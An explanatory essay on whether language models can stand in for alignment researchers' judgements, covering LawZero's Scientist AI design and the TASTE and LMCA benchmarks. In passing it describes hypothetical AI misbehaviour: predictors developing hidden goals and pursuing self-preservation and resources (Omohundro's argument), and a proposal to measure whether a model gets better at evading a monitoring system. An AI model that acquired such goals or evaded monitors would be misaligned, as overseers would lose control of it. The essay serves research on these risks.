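# Asking alignment researchers or predicting what they would say

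## What is the difference between a predicted verdict and a researcher's answer?

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Much of it is ordinary machine-learning work, in which a team trains a model, tests it for deception or flattery, and publishes the results. Other questions can't be settled by measurement, such as whether a safety argument covers the right danger, or whether a formal definition of "goal" captures what people fear from an AI system with goals. Those who have to decide such questions anyway rely on the judgement of people who have thought about them for years.

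Consulting alignment researchers takes time and money. A language model that has learned from their papers and forum posts can estimate in seconds what they would say about each new question. Whether that estimate can replace a consultation depends on the kind of question and on exactly what the model has estimated. This is easy to overlook because both methods produce statements of the form "researchers think that ...".

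### Questions without a test

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if people have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by weighing and debating arguments. Questions about ethics and free will are standard examples. Whether a fast algorithm for factoring integers exists is not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it, even though nobody knows the answer. Many topics include both kinds of question. Mathematics can show whether a list of properties for a voting rule contradicts itself, for example, but which properties the rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

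The second property excludes matters of taste. If arguments made no difference to a question, a poll of researchers would only record their preferences, and it would matter little whose they were.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, makes a similar distinction within alignment research. He calls research empirical if others can check it by experiment, and conceptual if neither experiments nor formal methods help much in judging the result. He classifies work by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, but it falls outside his category because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. Cooper and colleagues classify questions rather than research, which is more precise because a single project often contains both kinds. For example, a team that tests a model for deception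 gets measurements, but someone still has to judge whether the test measures deception at all.

For example, experiments on existing models are relevant to whether a system trained only to report probabilities will stay free of goals of its own as it grows more capable. But the question is about systems more capable than those models, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a goal.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, thinks such a system will stay free of goals if its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. He, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a harmful goal would produce many coordinated errors, and that this kind of training doesn't favour the rare systems that make them.

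The opposing view starts from an argument by the AI theorist Stephen Omohundro, which Bengio's team takes up as an objection. Omohundro argues that a capable system with almost any lasting goal will also come to pursue self-preservation and resources, because both help with the goal. Predicting accurately is a lasting goal too, so a capable enough system might learn to influence the world it has to predict.

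### Three queries that sound alike

A verdict is a researcher's bottom-line judgement on a question, which may be a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a probability. Someone who wants help with the question about goals can make three different queries, each with its own standard of correctness.

| Query | Applied to the question about goals | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is claim Q true? | Will such a system stay free of goals? | What such systems in fact do |
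| What would researcher R say about Q? | Would Bengio say that it will? | The verdict R would give if somebody asked |
| What does R say when asked? | Somebody puts the question to Bengio | R's reply, whatever it is |

A model's answer to the middle query is a predicted verdict, and the model that produces it is a predictor. It works from the papers, posts, reviews and ratings that show what researchers think. The last query calls for direct elicitation, which means asking real people through a survey, rating task, interview or structured discussion.

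A perfect prediction of what a researcher would say can still be a false answer to the question. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. It is true that he wrote this, but the claim is false, and a good predictor of Ptolemy would repeat it. Likewise, where researchers are wrong about alignment, an accurate prediction of their answers will be wrong about it too.

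AI safety researchers know this gap from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to output what it has internally worked out. In this literature, a model's "belief" is shorthand for whatever answer its internal computation supports. A developer could train two models on questions with human-written labels and end up with one that outputs its own belief and another that outputs what a person would say. Their outputs match wherever the labels are right, so the training score doesn't distinguish them. They differ on questions that people get wrong, which are often the questions the developer wanted a model for. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described his aim as access to "what the AI really thinks, rather than what a human would say".

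For predicted verdicts, the preference is reversed. The model should output what the person would say, and it fails if it outputs its own answer instead, even if that answer is correct. A user who wants to know what Bengio thinks isn't helped by a better-founded opinion wrongly attributed to him.

Ordinary language models mix up the question of what is true with the question of what someone would say. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview podcast, that one can only query a normal language model about how a person, perhaps of a chosen type, would respond. Companies then train these models further to give replies that users like. On this account, if someone asks a chat assistant outright whether the system will stay free of goals, the reply combines imitation of people with what users like to hear, so it doesn't cleanly answer either question.

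### How the Scientist AI design separates a claim from its author

LawZero has proposed a system, the Scientist AI, that would be trained from the start to keep the first two queries apart. Its central component is also called the Predictor, but unlike a predictor of verdicts, it takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which the input is "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

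The process begins with the same raw text that companies use to train language models. Software rewrites every record into one of two forms, which LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems take a factual form, "X". Everything else becomes a communication act, "A wrote X", with the source, place and date attached. Bengio puts even the claims in scientific papers in this second group. If an essay argued that predictive systems will develop goals, the data would therefore state that a certain author published that claim on a certain day, which is true even if the essay is wrong.

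The truth of the essay's claim then becomes a latent variable, a quantity that is not in the data and that the model has to infer. For every record of the form "A wrote X", the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of why A wrote it. Alternatively, A may belong to a group that shares the belief, or may want to persuade somebody. A second component, the Explainer, proposes these explanations, and the Predictor assigns each a probability.

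The target of training is the Bayesian posterior

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>),

the probability of a statement y in a context x, once the system has updated its starting assumptions P<sub>0</sub> on a dataset D<sub>n</sub> of n records. A small invented calculation shows how this pulls the two queries apart. Let claim Q start at a probability of 0.5. Researcher R would assert Q with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Before R has spoken, the answer to "would R assert Q?" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. After R asserts it, the probability that Q is true rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Now replace R with a partisan who would assert Q with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true. The opinion query returns 0.9, and the truth query stays at 0.5 even after the partisan has spoken.

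The same applies to repeated claims. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. A model that learns to continue text would come to repeat the claim, while one that learns from contextualized records would get better at describing the people who make it, without necessarily moving toward their view. This difference matters in a field as small as alignment, where a few prolific writers can supply much of the written record on a question.

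A user of the finished system would choose the factual form to get the probability that the claim is true, or the communication form to predict what a person would say. In principle, one system could give both numbers for the question about goals and show how much they differ.

This separation has the least support on conceptual questions. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee for claims that may lack a definite truth value, such as moral ones. In domains where the data contain only communication acts, they assume that factual explanations will prevail because one fact can account for many people's statements, and that the structure of language will help the distinction between fact and claim generalize to new subjects. They present both assumptions as not yet tested by experiments. The record on alignment's conceptual questions consists almost entirely of people's claims, so if the assumptions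 fail there, the factual form could return the field's opinion as if it were fact.

Bengio grants that the design solves only part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. With enough data and computing power, he argues, one could trust the system when it is confident that a statement is true or false, but it might still fail to report things it has worked out. Many conceptual questions would probably get the answer "unknown", which would carry little information. He also says he cannot completely rule out the meaning of the latent variables drifting. He suggests checking for this by comparing their meaning with the way a normal language model uses the same words.

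### What exists so far

The Scientist AI is a design with a mathematical argument behind it. Bengio and colleagues describe contextualization only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm, and leave the testing of their assumptions to future work. They do prove a theorem that bears on the question about goals:

ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

The left side is the probability that training, at step t, has produced a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with a safety filter in front of it. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training begins, in any group with similar training scores. C<sub>bad</sub> is the factor by which training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines, and the substantive question is whether R<sub>shell</sub> and C<sub>bad</sub>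 are small.

Neither can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a search would refute the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none could not establish it. In the team's example, a harm needs 10,000 separate errors, each present in one Predictor in a hundred. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that make all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The team adds that the theorem does not assume independence. A critic will focus on this point, since a hidden goal is the sort of thing that would make the errors occur together. The question remains conceptual despite the theorem.

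Anyone can get a predicted verdict from an existing language model today, but a truth query that training has separated from human opinion is still a proposal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and falls short of an absolute guarantee. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports public funding, in Canadian dollars, for a larger research team and computing infrastructure. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring magazine piece of November 2026.

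### Which researcher, and knowing what?

The question "What would researchers say?" has no definite answer unless it specifies which researchers. In one example from the collection by Cooper and colleagues, four raters scored the same critique of an argument for approval voting. Their scores for how strongly it attacked its target ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their scores for its overall quality ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. A single prediction of what "the experts" would say could therefore be far from some raters' scores for strength but close to all their scores for quality.

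A researcher's answer also depends on what they have read. Someone who has read the theorem may judge the question about goals differently from someone who knows only the slogan that a pure predictor has no goals. Even a researcher who has published a lot can leave a record that varies in confidence and scope. In his 2025 talk, Bengio was more convinced than ever that completely trustworthy machines are possible. The 2026 paper he leads claims that the risk is small under stated conditions, but concedes that nobody has formally established the central condition for specific scenarios. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have communicated the idea better, because his presentations had focused on predictors without goals and he is now also working on agents built from them. All three sources support predicting that he would answer "yes". They are much less helpful for predicting what probability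 he would give, or whether "system" includes an agent built around the Predictor.

A researcher's verdict can also depend on how long they have to consider the question. A first reaction is the verdict they give on meeting the question, and a reflective verdict is the one they hold after time, questioning and exposure to objections. Cooper and colleagues let raters add a new score alongside the old one after discussing a large disagreement. Their data can therefore contain two genuine verdicts from one person on one item, and a prediction that matches the first may miss the second.

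These choices determine what a test of a predictor shows. The usual measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two judges, human or model, give the same verdict on the same item. A fair test also needs an independent check from a held-out researcher, whose judgements weren't used to make the labels. High agreement with quick ratings from one small group is evidence only that the predictor can match that group's quick ratings. Other researchers might answer differently, and so might the same ones after an afternoon of argument.

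### Four claims in favour of asking

Even if someone has settled what a predictor should predict, and it does so correctly nearly every time, defenders of asking researchers directly can still make four claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. Researchers produce new arguments. Asked about a question, they sometimes raise a consideration that appears nowhere in the written record and that a model would not have supplied. The claim fails if models can supply such arguments just as well.

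2. Questioning improves verdicts. A researcher who has to meet objections reaches a reflective verdict that is better founded than the first reaction, and that a predictor could not have reached from the first reaction alone. If researchers seldom move, or move only because somebody pressed them, the advantage is small.

3. Researchers can judge questions that nobody has judged before. They can reason about an unfamiliar case directly, while a predictor has to extrapolate from verdicts on other cases. This predicts that a predictor's accuracy will drop on new questions by more than researchers' agreement with one another does.

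4. Researchers answer for what they say. Others can demand reasons from a named person, who can retract the verdict or lose standing over it, and nobody is in that position for a predicted verdict. The claim loses its force if the people who build or use a predictor can take on the same responsibility.

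## How well can models predict alignment researchers' judgements?

The evidence so far suggests that how well models predict researchers' verdicts depends on the kind of verdict. When researchers had chosen the better of two research proposals, the best model named their choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models come much closer to expert ratings when they judge the quality of a single argument.

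### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each proposal, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test never tried. It then wrote new proposals for 45 such questions, and filtering cut the 80 candidates per question to three. One of the remaining proposals would measure whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after reading transcripts of its own earlier sessions under that system.

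Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged the proposals, four researchers to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and stated how confident they were. They could revise their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs.

The team used these scores to build pairs of proposals with a clear winner. A pair qualified only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the original 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. A single researcher supplied the labels for 38 of these pairs.

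These pairs are unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so an ordinary pair may have almost no shared verdict to predict. On the selected pairs, held-out researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, based on 85 pairs because the other seven produced ties. Most pairs combined proposals from different questions, and often no held-out researcher had scored both, so the team drew a held-out score for each proposal separately and compared the two. The team thinks this slightly understates agreement, since people use a five-point scale differently. Agreement also depends on which pairs were dropped. When the team made most of those removals at random, it ranged from 70% to 82%.

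### What the models got right and wrong

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at the highest reasoning effort they could run, which let each model reason at length in text before answering. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, scored 51%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%.

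With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100. Fable 5 is at the upper edge of this range, and the other 18 models are inside it. Even if all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one scored above the range. But the test is too small to show that the other models have no ability. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score inside the range about half the time, so Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 could easily be as good as Fable 5.

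Fable 5's accuracy rose with reasoning effort, which is the best reason to think it wasn't just lucky. Its accuracy went from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the task, where it scored one proposal at a time without seeing the alternative. No other model gained from extra effort in both versions.

Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. The headline scores average over both orders, which partly cancels this effect, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

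Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. They saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said to ignore this. But when both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs with different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across five models.

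This bias explains only part of the shortfall, because 17 points on 18 pairs is about three more correct answers out of 92. Counting Fable 5's answers with the question visible for the 74 pairs and hidden for the 18 gives a total of about 65%. That total overstates the model's accuracy, because the better condition for each group was chosen after seeing the results, and it is still 12 points below the held-out researchers.

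The team added the researchers' past scores and comments on other proposals to the models' instructions to see whether this improved their predictions. They tested this with and without the rubric that the researchers had used. The table gives the percentage of labels that each model matched.

| Model | Neither | Rubric only | Past ratings only | Rubric and past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
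| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |

The past ratings helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but hurt Opus 5. Kimi K3's 66% is higher than any model's headline score, although with 19 models and four conditions, at least one score was likely to be high by chance. The justifications are another reason for caution, because models often picked up crude regularities, such as which techniques a certain researcher liked. One model's justification was that the researcher usually gave a 3, marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data, and reserved the rare 4s for security measurements on real software. The model chose between the two proposals on that basis. Such a rule may work for a while, but it fails when a good proposal uses a technique the researcher dislikes. The team therefore used the rubric alone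 for its headline scores.

In the headline test, the models had to predict a particular researcher's choice without seeing any of that researcher's earlier ratings. Baig and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinion on which proposal was stronger. Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels either way. Opus 5 matched 51% when predicting the researcher and 62% when giving its own view. With so few pairs, Opus 5's difference could be noise, but the results give no evidence that these models have a skill at predicting researchers separate from their general sense of a proposal's quality.

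Models may also have useful information that they don't use. The team had five models compare the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51), but for most models they were almost unrelated to the model's own preferences. Weighting these criteria differently might therefore improve predictions more than adding new knowledge would.

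### Why 77% is not the ceiling

It's easy to read 77% as the best score a model could get, but it is the rate at which two fallible judges agree. Suppose that researchers as a group have a preference on every pair, and that each researcher independently matches it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both match the group preference or both miss it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77,

which gives p ≈ 0.87. A model that always named the group preference would match the labels about 87% of the time, and so would agree with them more often than another researcher does.

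The same reasoning shows what a score of 60% amounts to. If a model names the group preference with probability q, it matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.87q + 0.13(1 − q) = 0.60,

which gives q ≈ 0.64. On this scale Fable 5 finds the group preference 64% of the time and a single researcher finds it 87% of the time, a wider gap than the one between 60% and 77%. If researchers' agreement were really 70% or 82%, the ends of the range above, a perfect predictor would match about 82% or 90% of the labels.

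The calculation assumes that p is the same for every pair and every researcher, and both assumptions are doubtful. Suppose researchers were unanimous on 54% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. They would still agree 77% of the time (54% plus half of 46%), but a perfect predictor of the majority view would now also be right only 77% of the time, because knowing the group's views would not help it predict a researcher's judgement on an evenly divided pair.

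The selection of labels has the opposite effect, because the team chose labels from researchers who were strongly confident, while the held-out researchers could have any level of confidence. If held-out researchers matched the group preference 80% of the time, the researchers who gave the labels would have to match it 95% of the time to produce the same agreement, and that would be the ceiling.

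The researchers' errors may not be independent either. If an appealing title misled two researchers in the same way, their agreement would overstate how well either represents the group's considered view. So 87% is best treated as a rough central figure. A predictor that had learned the habits of the one researcher who provided 38 of the labels could exceed any of these ceilings, but it would then be predicting that person's preferences rather than the group's.

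### Rating arguments one at a time

The more favourable evidence comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), Cooper and colleagues' collection of rated arguments. It pairs short texts, each defending a position, with arguments against them, on topics including decision theory, ethics, politics and AI risk. The collection held 951 rated arguments in their 2025 paper and had grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings by August 2026, when *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported model scores.

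Raters use a detailed rubric to assess how central the attacked point is to the text, how successfully the argument attacks it, whether the argument's claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is beside the point, and whether it sticks to a single issue. They then give an overall rating from 0 to 1, but don't say whether the position is true.

One text in the 2025 version contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. A better objection is that the "ought" is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true,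 since this endorses her moral beliefs too. The same raters gave this objection between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an older model, accepted the bad objection and rated its strength at 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Since experts don't agree perfectly with one another, the best achievable score is probably about 85.

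The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, at 60% of the total, with two other tests at 20% each. One tests whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The ceiling is about 100 for each of these two tests and 85 for LMCA, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, the highest score was 73.6 (± 2.1), by Opus 5.

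Of the three tests behind Opus 5's total of 73.6, only LMCA compares a model with human ratings, so the total doesn't measure how well Opus 5 predicts experts. The published weights imply that its LMCA score is at least 56, because it would need that score to reach 73.6 even with perfect scores on the other two tests.

Converting these correlations to accuracies allows a rough comparison with the choice between proposals. If the ratings followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.56 would mean that the model puts two randomly chosen arguments in the same order as the experts about 69% of the time, and a correlation of 0.85 would mean 82%. An accuracy of 60% would correspond to a correlation of 0.31. These numbers are approximate because real ratings cluster near 0 and 1. They probably understate the difference between the two tasks, since the proposal pairs all had a clear winner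 and should have been easier to order than random pairs.

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues see no sign of flattening, and they loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. The proposal test covered models released between October 2025 and July 2026, and the newest ones didn't score consistently better than the oldest. Haiku 4.5, the earliest and smallest of the Claude models in the test, got 56%, five points more than Opus 5.

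There are also reasons to discount the LMCA scores. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score mostly means agreement with her and a few colleagues. In the 2025 version, arguments written by models were disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the team were almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the writer's style. Cooper also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest model judges, which may have caught real mistakes but also moved some labels towards the models' answers. However, the team added arguments on which the best model judges disagreed, which made the collection harder.

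### Why arguments are easier to judge than proposals

Judges can find most of what they need in the rated argument and the rubric. To see that the objection about Bertie fails, they have to read the text carefully and notice the difference between stating a belief and reporting it. The rubric specifies what each score means. Cooper and colleagues chose this format because they think people can agree on the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. For example, nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is clearly irrelevant if someone defends utilitarianism only for finite populations.

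To judge a research proposal, someone has to predict what the experiment would show, know whether others have already done it, and decide how much the result would matter for systems that don't exist yet. None of this information is in the 250-word proposal. Researchers who agree with every sentence of it can still rank it differently because they expect different things from future AI or weigh novelty and feasibility differently. This makes their judgements harder for a model or a colleague to predict from the text.

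The breadth of the task is probably only part of the explanation. LMCA includes both wrong arguments and decisive ones, whereas the proposals all came from one process that had already discarded the weakest candidates. Similar items are harder for judges to rank. The researchers also had only 90 minutes before discussion for each set of fifteen proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, some of what the models failed to predict was noise in the researchers' hasty choices.

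Work on machine-learning research in general hasn't resolved this. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank papers by how fast they would gather citations. The models were quite bad at it, but the researchers suspected that citations are a poor measure of research quality. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed the narrower question of whether a proposed method is sound. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. A dataset of that size could at least distinguish a predictor with 60% accuracy from chance, which is barely possible with 92 pairs.

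Neither kind of test quite fits alignment's conceptual questions. Deciding whether a predictive system will stay free of goals requires an overall verdict. Choosing between proposals also requires one, but those proposals were all for empirical projects. LMCA covers conceptual topics but doesn't test overall verdicts. A model that rates every argument about such a system as Cooper would might still fail to predict her conclusion.

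### When the researchers are wrong

Suppose a future model reaches the ceiling on both tests. The judgements it reproduces might still be bad.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that human judgement is probably systematically flawed on some of the most important tasks in alignment, which also lack clear criteria for success. These tasks include deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about more advanced models, combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk, and choosing which research directions to pursue. The ten researchers were doing the last of these when they scored proposals.

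The support for this comes mainly from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because experiments could expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, a developer could deploy a system because it was mistakenly judged safe, and that the error might be discovered only when the system caused harm.

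The aether example shows that a whole field can share an error for decades, but not that alignment researchers share one now, or in which direction it would point. Averaging more verdicts will cancel errors that differ between researchers, as when one overrates a proposal and another underrates it, so a good predictor of the average could be more reliable than any single researcher. But averaging preserves a mistake they all make. Agreement rates can't show whether researchers share a mistake, because a shared mistake raises agreement just as a shared insight does. In the calculation above, a shared mistake would be part of the "group preference" that a perfect predictor learns to predict.

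Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with evidence. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe look convincing together, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong for the same reason. The same may be true of ten researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same forum posts. A predicted verdict adds no independent evidence, since the model learned from the same people.

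So far, this counts against asking researchers as much as against predicting their answers. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that if a developer trains a model to produce research that human judges approve of, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those the judges are least likely to notice. Replacing the judges with an accurate predictor of their approval would not remove this risk, because the predictor would predict approval for research with the same mistakes.

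Judges can be tested on questions whose answers are now known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on completed research that is too recent to be in their training data. For research proposals, the test could compare researchers' choices, a model's predictions of those choices, and the model's own preferences with what the projects later found. It might show that the model was sometimes right when it disagreed with researchers. Conceptual questions can't be checked this way.

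## What do speed, low cost and unlimited queries buy?

A predictor can be worth using even if it is less accurate than a researcher, because it can answer questions that nobody would pay a researcher to answer. The size of this advantage depends on how much a human judgement costs, which the published protocols give enough detail to work out.

### The price of a judgement

Baig and colleagues split the 45 questions in their proposal test into nine groups of five. For each group, four researchers each spent 90 minutes working alone and another 60 minutes discussing the questions with a partner, for a total of 90 researcher-hours. This produced 540 scores, but the team could build only 92 usable pairs from them, so each pair took about an hour of researcher time.

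Cooper and colleagues estimate that each rating in LMCA, the collection of rated arguments, took 5 to 15 minutes on average for short texts. At that pace, 2,140 ratings would take about 180 to 535 hours. Longer texts and discussion would add to the total. The team spent 7 to 8 hours discussing one set of roughly 50 arguments.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) itemises the cost of a study in which models replaced panels of experts. Its 3,715 calls to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 cost about $530 and took under two and a half hours in total. The average cost per call was 14 cents, but it ranged from 3 to 76 cents between experiments, depending on the model and the amount of text. The table applies the 14-cent average to both datasets and assumes that a researcher costs $100 an hour, which is cautious because Lorenz and Fritz note that experts may charge several hundred.

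| Dataset | Human judgements | Researcher time | Cost at $100 an hour | Same number of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 540 scores | 90 hours | $9,000 | $77 |
| LMCA | 2,140 ratings | 180–535 hours | $18,000–$54,000 | $304 |

Calls to newer models may cost more, but even at ten times the price, a model's score would cost $1.40, compared with about $17 for a researcher's score in TASTE.

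The table leaves out the effort of testing whether the predictor works. Researchers had to supply scores and ratings before anyone could measure how well models do on these tasks. The predictor saves effort only on later questions, so the saving is large for a team with thousands of similar questions and small for a team with one.

### Sorting thousands of proposals

Baig and colleagues used cheap model judgements to build their own test. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate proposals for each of 67 questions, 5,360 in total, and model graders helped cut these to 135 proposals for 45 questions. At six minutes per proposal, one researcher would have needed 536 hours to read every candidate once.

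Even a weak predictor can help with a job like this. Suppose it has to pick 100 proposals out of 1,000, and its scores and the researchers' scores follow a joint normal distribution. The best model's 60% accuracy on pairs then corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and its selection would include about 22 of the researchers' top 100, compared with 10 for a random selection. Opus 5's correlation on LMCA must have been at least 0.56, and a predictor with a correlation of 0.56 would find about 36.

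Spending about $140 to double the yield is worthwhile if the alternative is to pick at random, but not if the team then forgets about the rejected proposals, which would still include 78 of the best 100. The estimate of 22 is also probably too high, because the 60% comes from pairs with a clear winner and is barely distinguishable from chance.

### Checking answers against each other

With enough queries, a user can find some errors without knowing any of the right answers. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) is the part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index that does this. One of its rules is

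P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

The rule holds because A is true whenever A and B are both true. For example, let A be the claim that a system trained only to predict will stay free of goals, and let B be the claim that its developers can verify this. If one copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.4 and another copy gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5, at least one number is wrong, whatever such systems turn out to do.

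Cooper and colleagues used models to write close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, some about probabilities and others about orders of preference. An automated pipeline checked all of them, and the team then approved 567 by hand. Only those count towards the index. Each constraint needs at least two answers, so testing one person on the full set would take about 28,000 questions.

Models often break rules of this kind. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found low consistency across several model families, especially on rules about negation. Larger models weren't always more consistent. When one statement implied another, smaller models were more likely than larger ones to give the implied statement the higher probability, as logic requires.

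An inconsistency is harder to interpret when the model is predicting other people's verdicts. If a researcher holds inconsistent views, an accurate predictor should reproduce them. A group can also be inconsistent when none of its members are. Suppose one researcher accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". Average probabilities avoid this problem for the rule above, because if every researcher's P(A) is at least as high as their P(A and B), the same is true of the averages. The check therefore works best on predicted averages, though a model can still pass it with predictions that are consistent but wrong.

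### An expert panel made of models

The most developed use of cheap queries is Lorenz and Fritz's automated version of the Delphi method. The RAND Corporation created the original method in the 1950s for questions that nobody can settle by measurement. In a Delphi study, experts independently give estimates and explain them in writing. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

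Lorenz and Fritz gave every role to a model. Their usual panel is five instances of the same model, each given a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another instance summarises the first round without naming anyone. The panellists then revise their estimates, and the mean or median becomes the panel's answer.

The researchers first tested the panellists, in a single round without revision, on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate, and asked for an estimate based on the other agents' results and descriptions. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory doesn't seem to explain the models' accuracy, because their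 errors were 2.7 to 4.2 times as large when they had to recall results from one of the benchmarks without any context.

The task was easier than these correlations suggest. On one benchmark, knowing only whether a task involved finding, exploiting or repairing a flaw was enough to reach a correlation of 0.79. Within each type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71. The panellists also saw the scores of similar agents, so much of the work was interpolation. Questions about the goals of future AI systems have no similar cases with known answers to interpolate from.

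The comparison with human panels is more relevant to predicted verdicts. Malcolm Murray and colleagues had asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. The two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, so on these five questions both were closer to the first human panel than the second human panel was.

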